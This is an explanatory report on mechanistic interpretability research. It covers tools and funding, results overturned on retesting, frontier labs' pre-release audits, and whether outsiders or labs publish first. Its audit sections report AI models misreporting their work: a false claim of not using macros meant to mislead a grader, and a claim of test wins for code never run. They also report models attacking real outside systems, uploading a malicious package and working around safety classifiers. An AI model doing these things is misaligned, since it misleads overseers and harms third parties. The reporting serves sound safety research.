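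By January 2026, Neuronpedia ran several models on nnsight, including Llama 3.3 70B, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). In August, Lin released interp-engine, which now runs all of the site's main services.

Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the software processes text more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. His team compared its outputs with those of other interpretability tools on more than 50 models, found several errors in the other tools, and helped fix them. Numerical errors are therefore a risk with this kind of software in general, not just with TransformerLens.

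### Who maintains the tools, and who pays

Each of the three software projects depends heavily on one or two people. Meyer, a software engineer, asked on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on what became version 3 of TransformerLens, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have funded his work until the end of 2025. Nanda paid for the first two months and disclosed a conflict of interest as the library's creator. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

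He then had to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson did not name a funder in the release post for version 3.

SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research, which accepts donations through a non-profit called Ashgro. The first donation Lin received for Neuronpedia was $2,500, through Manifund. He also had a three-month grant, and when it was about to run out he wrote in an early post that he had spent his own money on servers and bills. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported him. Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy and Anthropic among its funders, and Anthropic also uses the site to publicise its own research.

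ARENA has much more money. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 (about $1 million), more than 30 times what Meyer had requested to maintain the library that the course teaches. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supported the 2026 courses.

Larson hopes to reduce the work of maintaining TransformerLens by having Claude draft the adapter for each new architecture and a volunteer finish it. If this works, TransformerLens could keep up with new models even with very few maintainers, but people would still have to check that the adapted model gives the same results as the original.

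## Results that did not survive retesting

Free tools and small open-weight models make it easy for researchers to check one another's work, and these checks have narrowed several results from earlier sections. Refusal depends on more than one direction, steering vectors shift the model's behavior the wrong way on some inputs, and sparse autoencoders often perform worse than simpler methods. The clearest cases come from tiny networks that perform a single mathematical task, because researchers can test an explanation of such a network on every possible input.

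### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Nanda and two of his co-authors were independent researchers, and the other two were at Berkeley. The team trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it began to get nearly every pair right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

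Nanda found that the network places each number at a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, much as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Its score for each possible answer c is close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), with wₖ = 2πk/113,

where a and b are the inputs, k is the number of times the 113 numbers wrap around the circle, and αₖ is a weight.

The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. With k = 2, the spacing is 144 degrees. The table shows the score for each answer, with both weights set to 1.

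| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A single circle would be enough to identify the right answer, but modulo 113 it gives the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network used five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

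The formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the network's loss by 70 percent. The team also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circular method took shape between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, before the network suddenly improved on new pairs.

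Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks can use a different method. The team, at MIT, named Nanda's method the Clock. In the second method, the Pizza, the network also puts the numbers on a circle but takes the point halfway between the two inputs and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. The score becomes

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

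Researchers can use the extra factor to tell the methods apart. Modulo 5, the sums 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three sums. The Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31 respectively, because the midpoint of two numbers on the circle is closer to the centre the farther apart they are.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In a network whose attention they had fixed in advance, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it as a rough fit. A network with ordinary attention, like Nanda's, used the Clock. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which feed-forward layers compute easily.

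The team then varied the width of the networks and the strength of their attention. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in a circle. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

Nanda's account of his own network held up, but it doesn't describe every small network that learns modular addition. Later work still starts from it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats the circles as established and studies how training produces them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single description that covers the different solutions networks learn.

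### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can change the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that small networks learn all such tasks with one general algorithm. MATS supported Chughtai during the project. The algorithm uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer by

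score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

The team's evidence looked strong. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variation in the scores. The team recovered the product matrices from the feed-forward activations almost perfectly. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the main representation's product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also found similar patterns in networks for seven groups.

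Ten months later, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reported a different algorithm in the same kind of network. Stander, Yu and colleagues, who were at EleutherAI, Brown University and the University of Geneva, noticed that a neuron's responses took only a few distinct values across inputs. Each value matched a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all rearrangements that move a particular object to a particular place.

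One neuron, for example, checks whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. That happens only if the first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is there to place 5. The neuron assigns a different number to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and subtracts the number for the place from which the second fills place 5. The result is zero only when the two places are the same. Together, 25 such checks, one for each pair of object and place, identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

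Both explanations fitted the same evidence because the two algorithms produce nearly the same numbers. A rearrangement of five objects can be written as a matrix of 25 zeros and ones, in which each entry records whether a given object goes to a given place. The main representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network is this matrix with a constant part removed. A network that stores these 25 facts therefore also stores the matrix, whether or not it multiplied two matrices to get it. Deleting that matrix from the activations would damage either algorithm.

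Counting shared cosets also ranks the candidate answers in the same order as the trace. Suppose the correct arrangement of four objects is 4, 1, 2, 3. The trace for a candidate is the number of places where it agrees with the correct arrangement, minus 1 for the constant part. For 4, 1, 3, 2, that is 2 minus 1, or 1.

Stander and colleagues therefore needed a test that could distinguish the coset account from the representation account. The network's neurons replace negative values with zero, so a neuron that checks for a zero total can't distinguish zero from a negative result. If the coset account is right, using the absolute value instead should help. When they made this change, average loss over 128 networks fell from about 0.000002 to almost nothing, with perfect accuracy. They wrote that the representation account does not predict this. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication,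 except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were incomplete. Wilson Wu was at the University of Colorado Boulder with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and his three co-authors were independent. They found that, in the networks they studied, the representation's matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, a structure both earlier teams had missed. For permutations of five objects, the simplest set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such a set has the properties noticed by both Chughtai's team and Stander's team.

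This also explained why networks preferred one four-dimensional representation to another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had been unable to do. The preferred one needs only 5 vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by more than that difference in the idealised network, the real network must also be right. This method took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input directly. A real explanation should make checking faster because it lets the program skip most of the cases.

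The team tried the program on 100 networks. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of them but guaranteed nothing for about half, and the team found that many of those networks did not match the explanation. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although the team cautions that this is only weak evidence against the coset account. The team also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe and got results in the same direction, so the interventions support that account less than they had seemed to.

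### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Patching a whole layer shows only roughly where a model stores something, so some researchers patch a single direction instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses training to find the directions along which a patch changes the output as intended.

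Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov and Lange did the work in MATS. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, stores the three values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The network ignores the first value and the second is always zero, so the output always equals the third value, x.

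Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run from the second along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which covers only the first two values, raises the reading along that direction by 2.83. This adds 2 to each of those values and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch picked up the difference between the runs from the first value, which does not affect the output, and changed the output through the second value, which is normally zero.

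The team found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the "Alice and Bob" example. They looked for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names each patch removed. When a patch removes more than 100 percent of the gap, the model on average scores the wrong name higher.

| Location | Whole activation | One direction | Direction without the part that the next step ignores |
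|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. Most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. At least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions can't affect its output, because it has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

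Two months later, several of the researchers behind distributed alignment search, most of them at Stanford, disputed the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that the check can reject a correct explanation. They applied it to the toy network's third value, which does carry the signal, and the value failed. After they removed the part of the value's direction that the output ignores, the patch changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

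They also pointed out that the feed-forward direction made GPT-2 choose the other name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that closes about half the gap could matter without changing the answer by itself. They had also acknowledged that which direction counts as the real one in the toy network is somewhat arbitrary.

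The reply is right that a single check can't establish whether a direction is real, but a successful patch is still not enough. Using the same search, both teams found that the residual stream after layer 8 carries the information about name order and that the feed-forward layer has little to do with it. For a researcher with no earlier circuit study for comparison, patching the whole component first is an easy precaution.

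### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers who have found a circuit usually report how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces on its own, which they call its faithfulness. On the two-name task, the standard score is

faithfulness = 100 × (score gap with only the circuit) / (score gap in the full model).

If the full model scores the right name 3.5 points above the wrong one and the circuit alone scores it 2.8 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 80 percent.

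To test a circuit on its own, researchers have to replace the rest of the model with something else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers do this. Miller was at the non-profit FAR AI, and the other two were independent. The paper lists six choices, including whether to replace whole components or only the connections between them, what values to put in, and whether to do so at every token. It compares seven well-known studies, no two of which made all six choices the same way.

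These choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing an activation with zeros removes everything it carried, including general information about grammar. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences removes only what differs between them, so the circuit no longer has to supply the grammar. The test also changes depending on whether the researcher starts from the normal prompt and corrupts the rest of the model, or starts from a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit. In the second case, information from the normal prompt can leak out through connections outside the circuit.

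The researchers who found the best-known circuit for the two-name task described it as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole components instead of individual connections. ACDC's results on tiny transformers depended on which values its developers patched in. Because scores depend on how a circuit is tested, a score of 80 percent in one study and 90 in another doesn't show which circuit is better. Miller and colleagues released a software library, AutoCircuit, that lets researchers test a circuit in many of these ways.

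### A lab's result that fellows corrected

Researchers at frontier labs have made comparable mistakes. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that can be trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction in each model, so researchers can compare a model before and after chat training. If a feature's direction has near-zero length in the original model, the feature looks like a concept that chat training added.

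*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, showed that many features a crosscoder had identified as unique to the chat model were also present in the base model. Minder and Dumas did the work as MATS fellows, with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda among their co-authors. The misidentification came from the crosscoder's L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation strength by the sum of the lengths of its decoder vectors in the two models.

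The penalty can hide a weak concept entirely. As with ordinary sparse autoencoders, it makes the reconstruction too small by half of the penalty's weight, α. If α is 0.1 and the original model represents a concept at strength 0.04, subtracting 0.05 gives a value below zero, so training sets it to zero and the concept seems to be missing.

The penalty also doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting one concept into two. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in each model has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Splitting the concept makes it look as if chat training removed one concept and added another.

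The team replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features are active. Representing a concept with two separate features then uses two of the available places, while a shared feature uses one, so training favours sharing. On Gemma 2 2B, the change greatly reduced both problems. The features still specific to the chat model included one for false information and several for different kinds of refusal. Retesting overturned the first interpretation of the crosscoder's results, but not the method itself.

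### Why these results failed, and who noticed

These results most often failed retesting because the original work was missing a comparison. Chughtai and colleagues collected four kinds of evidence for their algorithm but had no rival algorithm to test it against. Researchers who patch a single direction without also patching the whole layer cannot tell when the direction has a larger effect than the layer. The first crosscoder results did not include a direct check of whether the original model already had the concept. Early work on sparse autoencoders lacked a similar comparison.

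This gap is hard to close completely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether the evidence can ever single out one explanation, notes that researchers have proposed candidate algorithms by hand from a vast space of possible ones. Stander and colleagues found it hard to be confident in their conclusions even though they had every input, a small network and a well-understood mathematical problem.

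Small models are a less convincing explanation for these failures. Generalising from them is risky, as the Pizza networks showed, but researchers could find the errors only because the models were small. Nobody could run a proof like that of Wu and colleagues on a large language model today.

Selective examples are also less of a concern here than in steering demonstrations and attribution graphs, where researchers have said that they published their best cases. Chughtai and colleagues checked seven groups with several training runs each. The pattern they found was real, but they misinterpreted it.

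Other researchers challenged each of these results within a year.

| Result | Who published it | Who challenged it | Time between papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock method for addition | Independent researchers and Berkeley | MIT | 5 months |
| Matrix method for group operations | A MATS-supported team | EleutherAI and two universities | 10 months |
| Searching for single directions | Mostly Stanford researchers | MATS fellows and Nanda | 8 months |
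| Crosscoder features unique to one model | Anthropic | MATS fellows and colleagues | About 6 months |

The same people often worked on both the original results and the challenges to them. Nanda co-wrote the first two results in the table and two of the four challenges. Chughtai co-wrote the matrix account, the study of faithfulness scores and the crosscoder correction. Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for discussions, and thanked Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". This openness helped correct mistakes quickly, but the overlap also means that a fairly small group did much of the checking.

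These cases don't show that outsiders' results fail more often than the labs' results. They are all known failures, so they can't give a failure rate. A fair comparison would need a sample of claims from each group, chosen before anyone knew which would hold up, and similar effort in retesting both.

Outsiders' experiments are also easier to retest than the labs' experiments on their own commercial models. Anyone can train a one-layer network or download GPT-2 and repeat an outsider's experiment, often with the original code. Outsiders can test a lab's method on open-weight models, as the crosscoder team did, but they can't rerun an experiment on Claude's internals. Errors in the labs' findings about their commercial models are therefore less likely to become public, so a short list of known errors would not mean that those findings are more reliable.

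## What the frontier labs use, and what they built themselves

Anthropic now tests new Claude models partly through experiments on their activations, which outsiders normally can't repeat. Before a release, it looks inside the model for signs of deception and for reasoning the model leaves out of its answers. It publishes results in system cards, the long test reports that accompany new models. These cards are the most detailed public account of how a frontier lab uses interpretability, and much less is public about how OpenAI and Google use it.

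### Reading Claude before release

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic included a section of white-box analyses, which use a model's internals as well as its output to test it. One tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic trained it on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

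*Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. It flagged transcripts using features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). SAE features suit this job because a rough filter only has to point people to transcripts worth reading. But Chanin and colleagues' work on absorption showed that a feature can stay inactive when its concept is present, so the filter can miss some of those transcripts.

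Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences. In one case from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit, testers asked the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which looked like a lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. They concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

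They checked this with an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and the model gave more attention to this early answer than to the tool's result. The graph supported the more innocent explanation.

The audit of Mythos Preview found a more worrying case. The model had to complete a task without using macros, shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Nothing in its written output explained why. In the NLA's descriptions, the extra line was a way to mislead a grader.

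By September 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude-based investigator that used an NLA to read transcripts and looked for places where the model's activations differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings for people to review. In one transcript, the model had rewritten a computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no way to run code, and the NLA's descriptions at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

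Anthropic found other cases in which the model seemed to know it was breaking a rule, or left out a warning it considered important. It judged that these findings resembled those from earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. The analysis can't show how common such behaviour is, because the investigator read transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. All the activations came from an early version of the model. Claude also did much of the reading, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is slightly more lenient towards transcripts when told that Claude wrote them, by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

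For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also scored how often the model's internal recognition of a test influenced what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether the model would behave worse outside a test.

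Anthropic had already tried one way to find out in its research on the Jacobian lens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during safety tests. When they deleted the directions for these words, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

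### An investigation where interpretability helped only a little

Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins is a harder test because the behaviour was real. In four incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. The exercise prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic explained that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated.

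In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. It now believes the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and analyses of its activations "weakly suggested" that it was sometimes less confident internally than it claimed to be.

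The stronger evidence came from an experiment that doesn't need the model's activations. The investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it had received about whether the systems were real. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic had some warning that the model could behave this way. It reported in the Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as wrong. But Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment as severe as the break-ins.

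### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published less about this kind of audit. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model uses its chain of thought, the working it writes before answering, to reason about how it will be graded. Reading the chain of thought takes much less work than interpreting activations, but it would not have revealed why Mythos Preview wrote a false line about macros. OpenAI's clearest published use of interpretability on one of its own commercial models is the 2025 study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, which found the "toxic persona" feature.

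In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that over the previous year Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on test tasks. Much of this work falls outside mechanistic interpretability. One example of this approach is the team's comparison of probes and SAEs on harmful prompts, in which the simple probes performed better.

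### Where the methods came from

The table lists what the labs have documented. It counts a link to outside work only if the lab itself gives credit.

| Method | Origin | Documented use | Credit to outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders | Anthropic; Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method | Looking for unspoken reasoning in Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 | Yes, in Anthropic's paper on the method |
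| SAE features | Independent researchers and Anthropic | Flagging Mythos Preview's training transcripts; studying misalignment in GPT-4o | Yes, in Anthropic's 2023 paper |
| Attribution graphs | Anthropic, building on transcoders | Checking why Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result | Yes, to Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Steering vectors | Several groups, including a MATS team | Testing which features cause misalignment in GPT-4o | Yes, by OpenAI, to Turner and colleagues |
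| Jacobian lens | Anthropic, refining the logit lens | Research on safety tests and deliberately misaligned models | Yes, to the logit lens |
| Linear probes | University researchers | Google DeepMind's research on detecting harmful prompts | An older academic method |

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 cites only Anthropic's own paper for NLAs, so readers have to go to that paper to find the credit to Chalnev and to the work on activation oracles. Adam Karvonen, who led the oracle study, had done the chess research as an independent. Anthropic published the oracle study on its alignment blog in December 2025.

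Anthropic has also used steering in a product. When it released Claude Fable 5, it said that in a narrow set of cases it would modify users' requests or steer the model without telling them, to avoid helping others develop frontier models. After strong objections, it changed the policy within 48 hours, and it now always tells users when a safeguard switches them to a less capable model.

### What the labs built themselves

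The labs also produced much of the theory that outsiders use. In 2020, the circuits team that Chris Olah led at OpenAI argued that researchers could understand a network by studying its features and the connections between them. For example, the team found a car detector in an image-recognition network that used earlier detectors to check for windows near the top and wheels near the bottom.

At Anthropic, Olah and others extended this approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They studied tiny transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and showed that an attention head separately determines which earlier tokens to read and what to copy from them. Olah returned to the framework in 2025 because the team had no way to extract features when it wrote the original.

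#### Induction heads

The framework led to the discovery of induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. For example, if a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, induction heads let the model predict that "Okafor" comes next.

1. In an early layer, one attention head adds information about the previous token to each position. The position of "Okafor" now records that "Mrs" came just before it.
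2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer looks for positions that record "Mrs" as the previous token. It finds "Okafor" and raises that word's score.

The model therefore predicts "Okafor" even if the name never appeared in its training data. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output.

In 2022 Anthropic's researchers found that induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, at the same time as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They measured this improvement by comparing a model's error on the 500th token of a passage with its error on the 50th. In small models without feed-forward layers, they showed by intervention that induction heads caused most of the improvement. For larger models the evidence was mainly correlational. Even so, the result was unusually general, because this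 specific circuit appears in transformers of many sizes and helps to explain an important ability.

#### Toy models of superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition*, also from 2022, did something similar for polysemantic neurons. The researchers trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the matrix W has one column for each feature and b is a list of offsets. The simplest case of superposition has two features in one dimension. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. If only the first feature is active, x is (1, 0), the stored number is 1, and the output before ReLU is (1, −1). ReLU removes the negative number and leaves (1, 0), which is correct. If both are active, the stored number is 1 − 1 = 0 and the network loses both features.

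If two features are each active 5 percent of the time, independently of each other, exactly one is active 9.5 percent of the time and both are active 0.25 percent of the time. The network can therefore store an extra feature and rarely make a mistake. The researchers gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, it stored only the two most important. As the researchers made the features rarer, it stored four in opposite pairs, and then all five in a pentagon.

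The paper gave the field its main reason to try sparse autoencoders, but it didn't establish how much superposition real language models have, which is part of what Cammarata now disputes.

### What outsiders cannot do

Neither of these 2022 results required a frontier model, but much of the labs' recent work does. For example, to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Anthropic needed both the model's activations and its training data. An outside researcher can train an NLA on an open-weight model, but can't use one to find the cause of a fault in Claude.

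Scale is another barrier. OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 autoencoder on at least 800 times as much data as Cunningham and colleagues used for any of theirs. Outsiders can show that a method works on a small model, but they often can't afford to test it on a large one.

Outsiders also see few of the incidents from which they could learn what to look for. To check for further break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan. Some behaviour is too rare to find without such records. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it saw the model work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses.

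Outside researchers can negotiate access with a lab. Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can now study what the model wrote during the incident, but not its activations.

### What outsiders can do better or sooner

Outside researchers can more easily test whether a finding holds across models from different companies. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of the open-weight chat models they studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their main quantitative tests of NLAs on three Claude models, so those results don't show whether the method works as well on models with a different design or training. Others can test this when a lab describes its method clearly. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance,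 explains the Jacobian lens and reproduces a small example on an open model.

Negative results are also easier to publish when no employer has invested in the method. For example, a MATS project by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes rarely helped, though Google DeepMind also published similar results for its own SAEs. Kantamneni has since joined Anthropic, where he was one of three lead authors on the NLA paper.

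Independent researchers can also pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans. Chalnev developed his version of the NLA without a lab's research agenda, and Nanda did his Othello work over a weekend as a personal project. Someone who still wanted to reverse-engineer a network completely would find less support on Nanda's own team now than before it changed direction. But grants also constrain researchers, because funders' priorities change too.

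## Whether independent research leads or follows the labs

Outsiders published first on several of the methods that Anthropic now uses to examine Claude, but they have also spent much of their time extending Anthropic's ideas. Publication dates are the easiest evidence to compare. Outsiders clearly discovered glitch tokens, for example, and the lab involved seems to have reacted within days.

### Glitch tokens

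In February 2023 two MATS fellows, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, published a forum post titled *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They had been searching for inputs that push a language model towards a chosen output. While grouping the vectors that represent tokens, they kept finding the same strange strings near the centre of the set. When they prompted a version of GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". Other strings produced evasive or insulting replies.

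Many of the strings came from the internet, including the usernames of people on a Reddit forum who count upwards together, one number per post. OpenAI had probably built its list of tokens from text that contained these names very often, then trained the models on text that hardly contained them. A model learns about a token mainly when it occurs in the training text, so the models had learned almost nothing about these.

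According to a note added to the post nine days after it appeared, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT, although other versions of GPT-3 still behaved oddly. OpenAI's later models used a new token list that splits the username into ordinary pieces. The company had already introduced that list for another product in December 2022, so the post may have hurried the patch but did not cause the redesign. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere built on the discovery with an automatic check for poorly trained tokens, which they found in many other models.

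### What the dates show

The table lists the first publication on each side. "Outside" includes fellows, start-ups and projects with university co-authors.

| Idea | First outside work | First lab work | Who was first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nostalgebraist, August 2020 | Anthropic's refinement, the Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Outsiders, by almost 6 years |
| Transcoders for tracing circuits | Dunefsky and colleagues, June 2024 | Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, March 2025 | Outsiders, by 9 months |
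| Matryoshka autoencoders | Bussmann and colleagues, March 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Outsiders, by 9 months |
| Refusal direction | Arditi and colleagues, April 2024 | Meta's ReFAT defence, September 2024 | Outsiders, by 5 months |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models | Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Outsiders, by about 3 weeks |
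| Glitch tokens | Rumbelow and Watkins, February 2023 | OpenAI's apparent patch, February 2023 | Outsiders, by 9 days |
| Shared direction for emergent misalignment | Soligo and colleagues, June 2025 | Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2025 | Near-tie |
| Natural language autoencoders | Slava Chalnev, 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 | Near-tie |
| Superposition as a reason for dictionary learning | Conjecture, December 2022 | Anthropic, September 2022 | Labs, by 3 months |
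| Crosscoders | Minder, Dumas and colleagues, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Labs, by about 6 months |
| Better Jacobian lenses | The R-lens and J++ lens, by October 2026 | Anthropic's original, July 2026 | Labs, by under 4 months |

The longest gap is also the most misleading, because OpenAI's researchers were already using nostalgebraist's trick to label features in 2025, and people at the labs may have used it privately long before that. A table like this omits the labs' unpublished work. For example, Neel Nanda based TransformerLens on a private Anthropic tool, though it looks like an outside invention.

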